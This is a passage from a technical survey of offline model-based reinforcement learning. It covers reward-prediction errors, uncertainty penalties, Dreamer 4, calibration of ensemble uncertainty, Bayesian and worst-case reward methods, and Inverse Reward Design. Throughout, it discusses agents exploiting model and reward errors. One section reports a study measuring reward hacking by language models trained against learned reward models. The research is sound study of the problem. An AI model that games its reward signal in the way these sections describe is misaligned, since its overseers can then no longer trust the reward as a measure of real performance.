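The examples so far involve predicted rewards that are too high. Reward heads can also miss rewards, especially rare ones. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) reported that reward prediction is often the bottleneck for model-based agents when rewards are sparse. The method spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring time steps before training the reward head, so the head no longer has to predict exactly when the reward arrives. This improved results on long tasks with sparse rewards.

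Pessimism makes a missed reward worse. Suppose the true reward for completing a task is 1, and four reward heads predict 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.25, which is too low but still attracts the agent. Subtracting one standard deviation (0.43) gives −0.18, so the agent avoids the only state that gives a reward. If all four heads predict 0, the penalty changes nothing. Neither their average nor their disagreement then shows that the task can be completed, and an agent trained offline can't find out by trying it.

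### Dreamer 4: staying close to human play

Dreamer 4 learns from recorded Minecraft play, where rewards are sparse and the agent can't test its predictions. Hafner and colleagues train its reward head together with the policy head, after the world model has learned to predict video. From the transformer's output $h_t$ at each frame, the two heads predict the current and the next eight actions and rewards:

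$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p(a_{t+n}\mid h_t) - \sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p(r_{t+n}\mid h_t)$$

Each reward in the recordings thus provides nine training examples instead of one. Half of the training sequences also come from stretches of play where the player completes one of the tasks.

Selecting data for success makes rare rewards easier to learn, but it may make the reward predictions too high. Hafner and colleagues train the video prediction only on the unselected half of the data, because a model trained mostly on successes would generate too many of them. They train the reward head on the whole mixture. If players who reach a certain view succeed one time in ten, and the selection makes successes nine times as common relative to failures, the reward head will learn to predict success half the time.

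In the imagination phase, the reward head stays frozen along with the transformer, and a new value head learns from $\lambda$-returns, as in DreamerV3. The policy loss sorts the imagined states into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the chosen action has a positive or zero advantage, and a set $\mathcal{D}^-$, where it has a negative one:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[\ln\pi] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[\ln\pi] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})\big]$$

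In the first two terms, $\pi$ is the probability of the chosen action and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set in its subscript. In the last term, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all imagined states. The weights are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy that imitates human players.

The policy update uses only the sign of the advantage, so if a reward error turns a negative advantage positive, an error of 100 changes the policy no more than an error of 0.1. This limits the damage from extreme predictions but gives small errors more influence than they would have in DreamerV3. It would also change the effect of an uncertainty penalty, since a small penalty on a clearly positive advantage would do nothing.

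Dreamer 4 relies on the KL term instead of such a penalty. It has one reward head and one value head, so there is no ensemble whose disagreement it could penalize. If the policy always chooses an action that human players choose half the time in some state, the KL is 0.69, and if they choose it once in a thousand times, the KL is 6.9. But the term applies to one frame at a time, so small differences can compound over a sequence. If humans would choose each of twenty consecutive actions half the time, a policy that always chooses them produces that one-second sequence about a million times as often as the imitation policy would.

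The KL term also does not depend on whether the reward prediction is reliable. Hafner and colleagues report that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, and many of the 20 tasks consist of obtaining or crafting an item. If the reward head predicts a reward for a blurred inventory as if it contained a finished pickaxe, the policy can reach that situation by opening a crafting table. Human players do this all the time, so the KL penalty would be low.

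Dividing the agent's work into shorter tasks limits how far such errors reach. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but at 20 frames per second, a discount of 0.997 halves the weight of a reward every 11.5 seconds. Hafner and colleagues therefore guide the agent through a fixed list of 25 prompts, from collecting logs to mining diamonds.

Training in imagination improved play in the real game. Over 1,000 episodes, the imitation policy made an iron pickaxe 16.9 per cent of the time and the full agent 29.0 per cent, and the average time needed in successful episodes fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The full agent occasionally found diamonds, which the imitation policy never did. Success on easy steps changed little, with the rate for obtaining cobblestone going from 97.2 to 95.9 per cent. A policy that mainly exploited errors in the reward head would not have made these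 gains in the real game.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the result to the accuracy of the world model, which comes from the model's size and its large, varied dataset. The KL term may matter just as much, but the published comparisons don't include an agent trained without it. They also don't show how far the predicted rewards exceeded the real ones. Minecraft records the events that define the real rewards, so running the frozen reward head on the test episodes would show how often it predicts a success that didn't happen.

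## How well uncertainty estimates track errors, and what penalties cost

The guarantees for MOPO, MOReL and their successors hold only if the penalty is at least as large as the model's real error. An offline agent can't check this because it never tries its imagined actions in the real environment. Researchers can check it by replaying those actions in a simulator and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

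### Order and size

A penalty should be larger where the model is more wrong, and it should be large enough. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of states by penalty matches their ranking by error. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Coverage, the share of errors that fall within the predicted range, measures whether the penalties are large enough. If errors are normally distributed and the predicted standard deviation is right, about 68 per cent of them fall within one standard deviation and 95 per cent within two.

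Suppose the errors at four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the penalties are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The rank correlation is perfect, but every penalty is ten times too small, so setting $\lambda = 10$ corrects all four. If the last penalty were 0.31, the rank correlation would still be perfect, but the same $\lambda$ would give the last state a penalty of only 3.1, less than its error of 4.

Good calibration is also a weaker condition than the theorems require. An admissible error estimator must bound every error, but about a third of errors exceed a perfectly calibrated standard deviation.

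### Errors in the predicted state

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made an early systematic comparison of six penalties on D4RL. They first tested each world model on data recorded from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined actions in the real simulator. The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error in the predicted next state.

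| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-probabilities (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
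| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation here combines the models' disagreement with the noise each one predicts. Its square, the sixth penalty, did about as well. LOMPO's penalty did badly, though Lu and colleagues note that it was designed for latent states, which behave more regularly.

On HalfCheetah, the useful penalties all became less accurate when the policies were exploiting the model, which is when an agent most needs them.

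Errors along a rollout tended to come in spikes from which the model could recover. The ensemble standard deviation was higher at a randomly chosen spike than at a randomly chosen ordinary step about 90 per cent of the time. It was less good at identifying the largest errors. When Lu and colleagues used it to find the worst 1 per cent, its average precision was 0.25, so roughly three in four of the steps it flagged were false alarms.

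A later test found a much larger error in the size of the uncertainty estimates. RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot, penalises disagreement among its five prediction heads. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released version on ten 20-second recordings. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6 per cent of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 16 per cent for a single step. To reach 68 per cent, the share expected for a calibrated normal distribution, the predicted standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100.

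This is partly because the five heads share a network that makes up 89 per cent of each member's parameters, so they can't disagree about anything that network has missed. The released code also feeds the heads' average prediction back to all of them at each step. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only that step, while the error has been building up since the start. Letting each head follow its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps to 33 per cent.

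MOPO's theorem concerns one-step errors, so the shortfall at 100 steps doesn't contradict it. The one-step shortfall does matter, though a larger $\lambda$ could make up for some of it. But even when Singh rescaled the spread separately for each horizon, two standard deviations covered only 84 per cent of errors at 100 steps, not 95 per cent. Very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, and an optimiser is likely to find them. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on a robot's performance is unknown.

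Any such figure also depends on which policy generated the test data. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) argues that when the policy changes but the world model stays fixed, the model's errors have to be judged on the situations the new policy reaches. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) likewise found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data.

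### Errors in the predicted reward

There is little evidence on whether uncertainty estimates track reward errors. Lu and colleagues tested models that predict both the next state and the reward, but they compared uncertainty with error only for the next state. Singh wanted to compare the penalty with the error in predicted return but could not, because the robot's reward depends on its commanded walking speed, which the recordings leave out.

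Vakalis measured reward error separately in five released sizes of TD-MPC2, the planning agent with a decision-time penalty. On a simulated cheetah-running task, the reward error was between 0.03 and 0.09 for every size. The error in predicting how actions change the robot's movement varied much more, and its rank correlation with the agent's return was −0.90. The largest model had one of the lowest reward errors, the highest movement error and a collapsed return. This suggests that the reward head wasn't the weak point on this task, but five related models on one task with an easily predicted reward are weak evidence. The results also don't test a penalty, since nobody compared the reward error with an uncertainty estimate.

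The most direct evidence comes from a toy problem in which Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on data from only one of two slot machines. The models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the machine missing from the data. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test reward heads that read camera images or latent states.

Sparse rewards are probably harder. On tasks with a simulated hand, where rewards are rare, the agent tuned by Lu and colleagues scored well below CQL on most datasets (for example, 50.6 against 107.0 for expert pen-turning). They suspected that the world model had failed to learn the reward.

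A penalty on state uncertainty can't replace a missing part of the objective. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its planner minimised the distance to the goal plus $\lambda$ times a risk term. When the risk term was disagreement about the robot's next states, collisions rose from 26 per cent of episodes at $\lambda = 0$ to 34 per cent at $\lambda = 5$. Collisions fell to 14 per cent when the risk term was the output of a small network trained on past collisions.

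The correlation between state uncertainty and closeness to a collision was only 0.11. Wang attributes the extra collisions to the planner choosing predictable routes, some of which ran close to obstacles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to uncertainty penalties, because without the risk term the planner's objective didn't include collisions. MOPO's penalty is meant to correct errors in an objective the agent already has. Wang also limits the finding to settings where the robot can't see everything and costs change abruptly.

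### A penalty that is too small or too large

Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three places. The discount factor is 0.99, so each return is 100 times the reward per step. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the spread of the reward heads' predictions.

| Place | True reward | Predicted reward | Spread | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 3$ | Score, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
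| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Less familiar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Overrated | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.80 |

The spread is largest in the overrated place, as it should be. But at $\lambda = 1$ the penalty there is 0.3 and the error is 1.0, so the agent settles there and gets a return of 20. It would do the same even if the penalty were at least as large as the error in a thousand other places.

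At $\lambda = 10$ the penalty exceeds the error everywhere, as the theorems require, so the agent's lower bound is valid. But the agent picks the familiar place and gets 50, although 80 was available.

At $\lambda = 3$ the agent makes the best choice, although the penalty in the overrated place is still slightly too small to guarantee a lower bound. Any $\lambda$ between 2 and 3.75 leads to the same choice, but finding that range requires knowing the true rewards.

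### Varying the penalty on a simulated robot

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, built a world model for the same kind of four-legged robot used with RWM-U. During training, they cut each predicted sequence short once disagreement among the model's five heads passed a threshold. This matched the accuracy of training on fixed 32-step sequences and took about 72 per cent fewer prediction steps. They describe the threshold as a rule of thumb for training, with no guaranteed coverage.

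They then trained walking policies inside the model with several values of $\lambda$, and compared the imagined reward for following commands with the reward in a physics simulator. Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. As $\lambda$ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated reward narrowed, but the imagined task reward also fell. How they had trained the world model made no clear difference to the policies.

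The narrower gap is expected if the penalty discourages exploitation, but it doesn't mean the robot walks better. A policy that earns 10 in imagination and 6 in the simulator has a gap of 4, but it is better than one that earns 5 in both and has no gap. To choose $\lambda$, an engineer has to look at the reward in the simulator.

### The case against explicit pessimism

Ni and colleagues question whether an offline agent should be pessimistic at all. Many pessimistic methods amount to preparing for the worst model $m$ in a set $\mathfrak{M}$ that fits the data. A Bayesian agent instead weights each model by how plausible the data make it, and maximises the average return:

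$$\text{pessimistic: } \max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J(\pi, m) \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\big[J(\pi, m)\big]$$

The Bayesian agent's policy has a memory, so after deployment the agent can learn from experience which models are wrong. This helps in the slot machine example, where the familiar machine pays out half the time and the data contain nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the familiar machine and wins about 50 times in 100 rounds. A Bayesian agent might try the unknown machine for ten rounds and then stick with the better one. It would win about 47 times if the unknown machine pays out 20 per cent of the time, and about 90 times if that machine pays out 90 per cent of the time.

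To scale this up to robots, the NEUBAY agent trains 100 world models and follows a single one throughout each imagined rollout. It uses long rollouts instead of a penalty to limit how much it overestimates values. To reduce the prediction errors that build up over so many steps, each world model normalises its internal features (layer normalisation), which caps how far a predicted state can move in one step.

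NEUBAY also ends a rollout when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It therefore still uses uncertainty, much as MOReL's cut-off does, but its value head estimates the rest of the return where MOReL would send the agent to HALT. When Ni and colleagues ended rollouts sooner by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the agent relied on inflated values again.

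Results depended heavily on the type of data:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

Pessimistic methods still score higher on most narrow datasets, and the best of them had a higher average on every benchmark. The margin was small on those 12 D4RL datasets (83.6 against 80.1) but large on AntMaze (64.9 against 28.8), where a simulated ant must get through a maze for a single reward.

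Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a fairer test. A small penalty hardly changed its average D4RL score, and a large one reduced it to 57.4. But on medium-quality Hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On AntMaze, penalties made NEUBAY worse, so the lead of pessimistic methods there must come partly from something else. Ni and colleagues recommend bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

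Long rollouts also make NEUBAY depend heavily on its predicted rewards. If all 100 models predict too high a reward for a state, the agent will go there. It can correct the mistake only if it receives real rewards after deployment and making the mistake once is tolerable.

An agent can also be both Bayesian and pessimistic. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026), the agent averages the $k$ lowest predictions of future value, weighting each prediction $q_i$ in proportion to $\exp(-q_i/c)$. A larger $c$ makes the agent less pessimistic. If four models predict 40, 50, 50 and 60, then with $k = 2$ and $c = 10$ the agent uses 42.7, which is between the minimum of 40 and the four-model average of 50.

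The accompanying guarantee is loose. Even if the ensemble is certain to contain the true dynamics, the theorem allows the estimate to exceed the true return by up to $c\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$, which is 686 in this example at a discount of 0.99. The formula also uses the same reward for every model, so it is pessimistic only about the dynamics.

### Tuning and fair comparison

Designers often choose $\lambda$ by trying policies in the real environment, as MOPO's designers did. Lu and colleagues showed how much this can matter. With the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, their search chose weights from 0.99 to 37.28, depending on the dataset. Tuning the weight, the type of penalty, the rollout length and the number of models raised the average score from 34.2, for their own run of MOPO, to 65.2. With one setting for all the datasets and a weight that adjusted itself during training,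 the average was 49.0. Ni and colleagues' agent, which isn't pessimistic, also had the advantage of tuning in the true environment, where they chose two settings for each dataset.

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) propose counting these trials. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, which must stay the same for every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from those ranges, then repeatedly pick eight at random and simulate an engineer who tests them one episode at a time. The resulting curve shows how good the chosen policy is after any number of trials.

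MOPO, MOReL and COMBO did poorly under these rules. Outside the locomotion tasks their designers developed them for, none ranked higher than sixth of ten methods, and none beat plain imitation of the data, regardless of the number of trials. But the penalty may not be the cause. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's world model and penalty but replaced its policy optimiser, the new agent beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest.

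More testing sometimes led to a worse choice at first. Some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. An engineer who had seen one episode of each could easily prefer these policies, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

Their unified implementation also shows how easy it is to leave reward uncertainty out of the penalty. Every model in the ensemble predicts a reward, but the penalty measures only how much the models disagree about the change in state.

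### When online training follows

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that pessimism during offline training made later online training less safe for language models. They used direct preference optimisation to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers. The versions had different values of $\beta$ (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour.

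Each version then trained online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three learned reward models as its reward. The researchers tracked the share of correct answers but didn't train on it. At each step $t$ they calculated

$$G(t) = \frac{\hat r(t)}{|\hat r(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{r(t)}{|r(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r$ is the accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Their measure of reward hacking adds up $G$ over the steps where it is positive. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with $\beta$.

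The result is fragile. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. $G$ was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown proportionally more than the learned reward. In the least conservative run it reached about −3 million, a value the formula gives if the starting accuracy was zero and later accuracy was about 36 per cent. The setting $\beta$ also scaled a penalty during the online phase, so the runs differed in more than their offline training.

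The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, which drives it towards answers that the reward models misjudge. But the three versions' outputs were almost equally random before online training, and in the paper's own derivation randomness increases with $\beta$. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the answers were closer to the reward models' training data.

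Little of this applies directly to agents with a world model. The language model has no imagined states or transition errors, and $\beta$, like the KL term in Dreamer 4, limits changes in behaviour without lowering any reward estimate. The reward models also stayed fixed during online training, whereas a Dreamer or MuZero agent that returns to its environment updates its reward head.

The design resembles one plausible case, an agent that trains cautiously offline and then continues training in imagination against a frozen reward head. Sahoo and colleagues measured the reward models' disagreement throughout the online phase but never subtracted it from the reward. Caution in the first stage gives no protection against answers the reward models overrate in the second if the optimiser then maximises their average score without a penalty.

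## What worst-case reasoning over reward functions guarantees

The penalties in earlier sections lower a single reward estimate where it looks doubtful. A worst-case reward method instead uses a set of candidate reward functions. It scores each policy by its lowest average return across the candidates, then picks the policy with the highest score. If the true reward function is among the candidates, that policy's true average return is at least its score.

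### The guarantee and its conditions

Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment under reward function $r$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of candidates. The agent chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r)$$

If the true reward function $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, then

$$J(\hat\pi, r^*) \;\ge\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\hat\pi, r) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r)$$

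The inequality holds because $r^*$ is in the set, and a minimum over a set can't exceed the value for any member. The equality follows from how the agent chose $\hat\pi$.

This argument avoids the selection effect. In the section on tree search, the penalty had to be ten times as large to cover any choice among 100 policies as to cover one policy fixed in advance. Here the only uncertain assumption is that $r^*$ is in the set. If that holds with 95 per cent probability, so does the guarantee, however many policies the agent compares.

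The guarantee can still be worthless. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, each policy's minimum is zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. For any policy $\pi$, the same argument gives

$$J(\pi, r^*) - J(\hat\pi, r^*) \;\le\; J(\pi, r^*) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r)$$

so the agent falls short of $\pi$ by at most the amount by which the worst candidate undervalues $\pi$. A smaller set gives a better policy but is more likely to leave out the truth.

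The guarantee also depends on the agent correctly predicting where its actions lead. If errors in its transition model can inflate the predicted return by up to 5, the guaranteed return falls by 5. MOPO's bound instead hedges against transition errors and takes the reward as known. The minimum could also include several transition models, but *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the worst case over a general set of them is strongly NP-hard, even if the set is convex, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. With known transitions and a short list of reward functions, a small environment needs only a linear programme, because each return is a weighted sum of the policy's visit counts.

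Imperfect optimisation affects the guarantee in two ways. If the agent finds a policy whose worst-case return is 2 below the best available, the guarantee falls by 2. But if the agent fails to find the least favourable reward function for a policy, it can overestimate that policy's worst-case return by any amount. It will then tend to choose policies it has overestimated, which is another case of model exploitation.

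### One candidate for the whole path, or one for each state

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the reward. The first assigns a reward of 1 to state A and 0 to state B, and the second assigns the reverse. The agent can take a path through both states or go to a safe state with a reward of 0.6 under either hypothesis. Rewards are not discounted.

| Plan | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest total | Sum of the lowest rewards |
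|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe state | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A joint worst case evaluates the whole path under one hypothesis at a time, and the path's total reward is 1 under each. A pointwise worst case takes the lowest reward at each state separately, so it scores the path as if A and B both had reward 0, which neither hypothesis allows. The agent therefore chooses the safe state.

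The pointwise score is cheaper to compute, and it is still a valid lower bound, because

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(s_t, a_t) \;\le\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

If the transitions are right, the guarantee requires only that the true reward is never below the minimum used at any state-action pair the policy visits. The two sides of the inequality are equal if one candidate reward function gives the lowest reward at every step along the path. Otherwise the agent may give up return without any benefit, as it gives up 0.4 here.

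Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the pointwise method, which takes the minimum inside each Bellman update, gives the worst case for a larger set than $\mathcal{R}$. This is the smallest rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{R}$, where rectangular means that the reward can vary independently from state to state. In the example, it contains four reward functions instead of two. If the two hypotheses differed at 20 states, it would contain more than a million.

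Subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward is also a pointwise method. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that if the reward for each state-action pair can vary independently within a radius $\alpha_{s,a}$ of the estimate, the worst reward is the estimate minus $\alpha_{s,a}$, whatever the policy. Training on $\hat r - u_r$ is therefore exact worst-case reasoning over every reward function within $u_r$ of $\hat r$.

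Gadot and colleagues study a set that limits the total error instead. If the squared errors over all state-action pairs sum to at most $\alpha^2$, the worst-case return is

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r) = J(\pi, \hat r) - \alpha\,\|d^\pi\|_2$$

where $d^\pi$ lists the policy's discounted visits to each pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the visits sum to 100. For $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy that always repeats one pair loses 0.5 × 100 = 50, while one that spreads its visits evenly over 100 pairs loses 0.5 × 10 = 5. If every pair could be wrong by 0.5 independently, both would lose 50. The coupled penalty thus falls hardest on policies that could collect the same error again and again. But it depends on the policy, so the agent can't subtract it from the rewards in advance. Gadot and colleagues use a policy-gradient method instead, and prove that it converges to the best worst-case return.

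They compared the two kinds of set in a small environment with known transitions, using 1,000 randomly drawn test reward functions whose errors were correlated between states. The policy trained with the coupled set had a better average result over the worst 5 per cent of draws than the one trained with the rectangular set, and its result depended less on the chosen radius. Rectangular sets are expected to do badly when errors are correlated, so the test shows that they can lead to a worse policy but not how often this happens.

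The larger set has the advantage of covering some reward functions outside the original candidates, because it mixes values from different candidates. For example, if A and B both actually give 0 reward, neither hypothesis is correct. The joint method takes the path and earns 0 despite its guarantee of 1, while the pointwise method earns 0.6.

An agent that plans against the joint worst case can also lose its guarantee if it replans at every step. Suppose the safe state can also be reached from A, and the agent doesn't observe the reward it receives at A. At the start, the best plan is A, then B, with a guaranteed total of 1. After the agent leaves A, however, B is worth 0 in the worst case and the safe state is worth 0.6, so the agent goes to the safe state instead. Under hypothesis 2, its total is then only 0.6. To keep the guarantee of 1, the agent must either follow the original plan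 or keep a running total of reward under each hypothesis. The pointwise method avoids this problem because it is equivalent to ordinary planning with lower rewards.

The guarantee also does not apply to each episode. If the agent can visit only A or B, any fixed choice has a worst case of 0. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns 0.5 on average under either hypothesis, but half of the episodes still earn nothing.

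### Rewards learned from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge which of two recorded runs, or trajectories, is better than to give each one a number. The usual model of such judgements is

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward for the whole trajectory. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes none of these probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant. A worst case over absolute returns nevertheless depends on it.

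| Plan | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest return | Lowest return relative to recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| X | 11 | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| Y | 13 | 19 | 13 | −1 |

The agent picks Y if it ranks plans by their lowest return across the hypotheses. Subtracting 10 from every return under hypothesis 2 fits the comparisons just as well, but it reduces Y's lowest return to 9, so the agent picks X. If the agent first subtracts the recorded behaviour's return from each plan's return under the same hypothesis, the constant cancels and it picks X in both cases.

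The method in Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is built on this subtraction. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, takes $N$ pairs of trajectories, with one of each pair drawn from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the other from $\mu_1$, and a person's preference for each pair. It finds the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The confidence set $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$ then contains every reward function in a chosen class whose log-likelihood is within a margin $\zeta$ of that of $\hat r$. With known transitions, the policy is

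$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \Big( J(\pi, r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big)$$

Zhan and colleagues recommend using $\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$ as the reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. A policy that reproduces the reference scores 0 under every reward function, so the best score is at least 0. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. This holds even with few comparisons, although the agent may then do no better than the reference.

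How much better it does depends on the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy falls short of any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ by at most

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}, r^*) - J(\hat\pi, r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\, C_r^2\, \kappa^2 \log\big(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta\big)}{N}}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal{N}(1/N)$ measures the size of the class of reward functions. Ignoring the slowly changing logarithm, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

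The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward differences. It is large when preferences can be nearly unanimous, because a 99.9 per cent preference is hard to tell from a 99.99 per cent one. $\kappa$ is about 150 if trajectory rewards range from 0 to 5, and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. Getting the same bound with the wider range takes over 20,000 times as many comparisons.

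The coverage coefficient $C_r$ compares the error that matters for the target policy with the typical error on the recorded pairs. Write $\Delta_r(\tau, \tau')$ for the error that $r$ makes about the difference in reward between two trajectories. Then

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{tar}},\, \tau' \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_0,\, \tau' \sim \mu_1}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}$$

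where the supremum runs over the whole class. The data need to cover only the target policy. If that policy produces no trajectory more than 100 times as often as $\mu_0$ does, and $\mu_1$ is the reference, $C_r$ is at most 10.

In the worst case, though, the data have to cover whole trajectories, a much stronger requirement than covering single actions. If the data contain each of the target's actions half as often as the target takes them, independently over 20 steps, they contain the full sequence about a million times less often. Zhan and colleagues show that this requirement can't be avoided in general. In their example, every recorded trajectory contains action 1 once and action 2 once in its last two steps. One reward function gives 1 each time action 1 is taken, and another gives 1 each time action 2 is taken. Every recorded trajectory is worth 1 under both functions, so comparing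 trajectories can't distinguish them, even though the data include both actions at each of those steps. The best return is 2 under either function, but every policy must fall short of it by at least 1 under one of them. Rewards recorded at each step would distinguish the two functions.

For unknown transitions, the algorithm builds a second confidence set and takes the minimum over both. The bound gains a second term,

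$$H r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\, C_P^2 \log\big(H \mathcal{N}_P(1/N)/\delta\big)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ is the largest trajectory reward, and $C_P$ and $\mathcal{N}_P$ play the same roles for transitions. This term remains even if the target is the reference, so the assurance of never doing worse than the reference now has a margin of error.

FREEHAND's planning step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty on reward functions that fit the preferences poorly, then training the policy and the reward function against each other by gradient steps, but they ran no experiments with this version. Later methods also aim to be practical. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* sets up a game between policy and model and keeps a guarantee without an explicit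 confidence set. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* offers a tractable way to improve on an arbitrary reference policy.

### Inverse Reward Design

A set of candidate reward functions can also come from one that a designer wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and the strength of that evidence depends on the situations the designer had in mind.

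In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with no lava and doesn't think to mention lava in the reward. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive straight into lava.

The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ records features such as the terrain crossed and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Suppose Alice wants $w^*$ and writes $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$. The model assumes that she is likely to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

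$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

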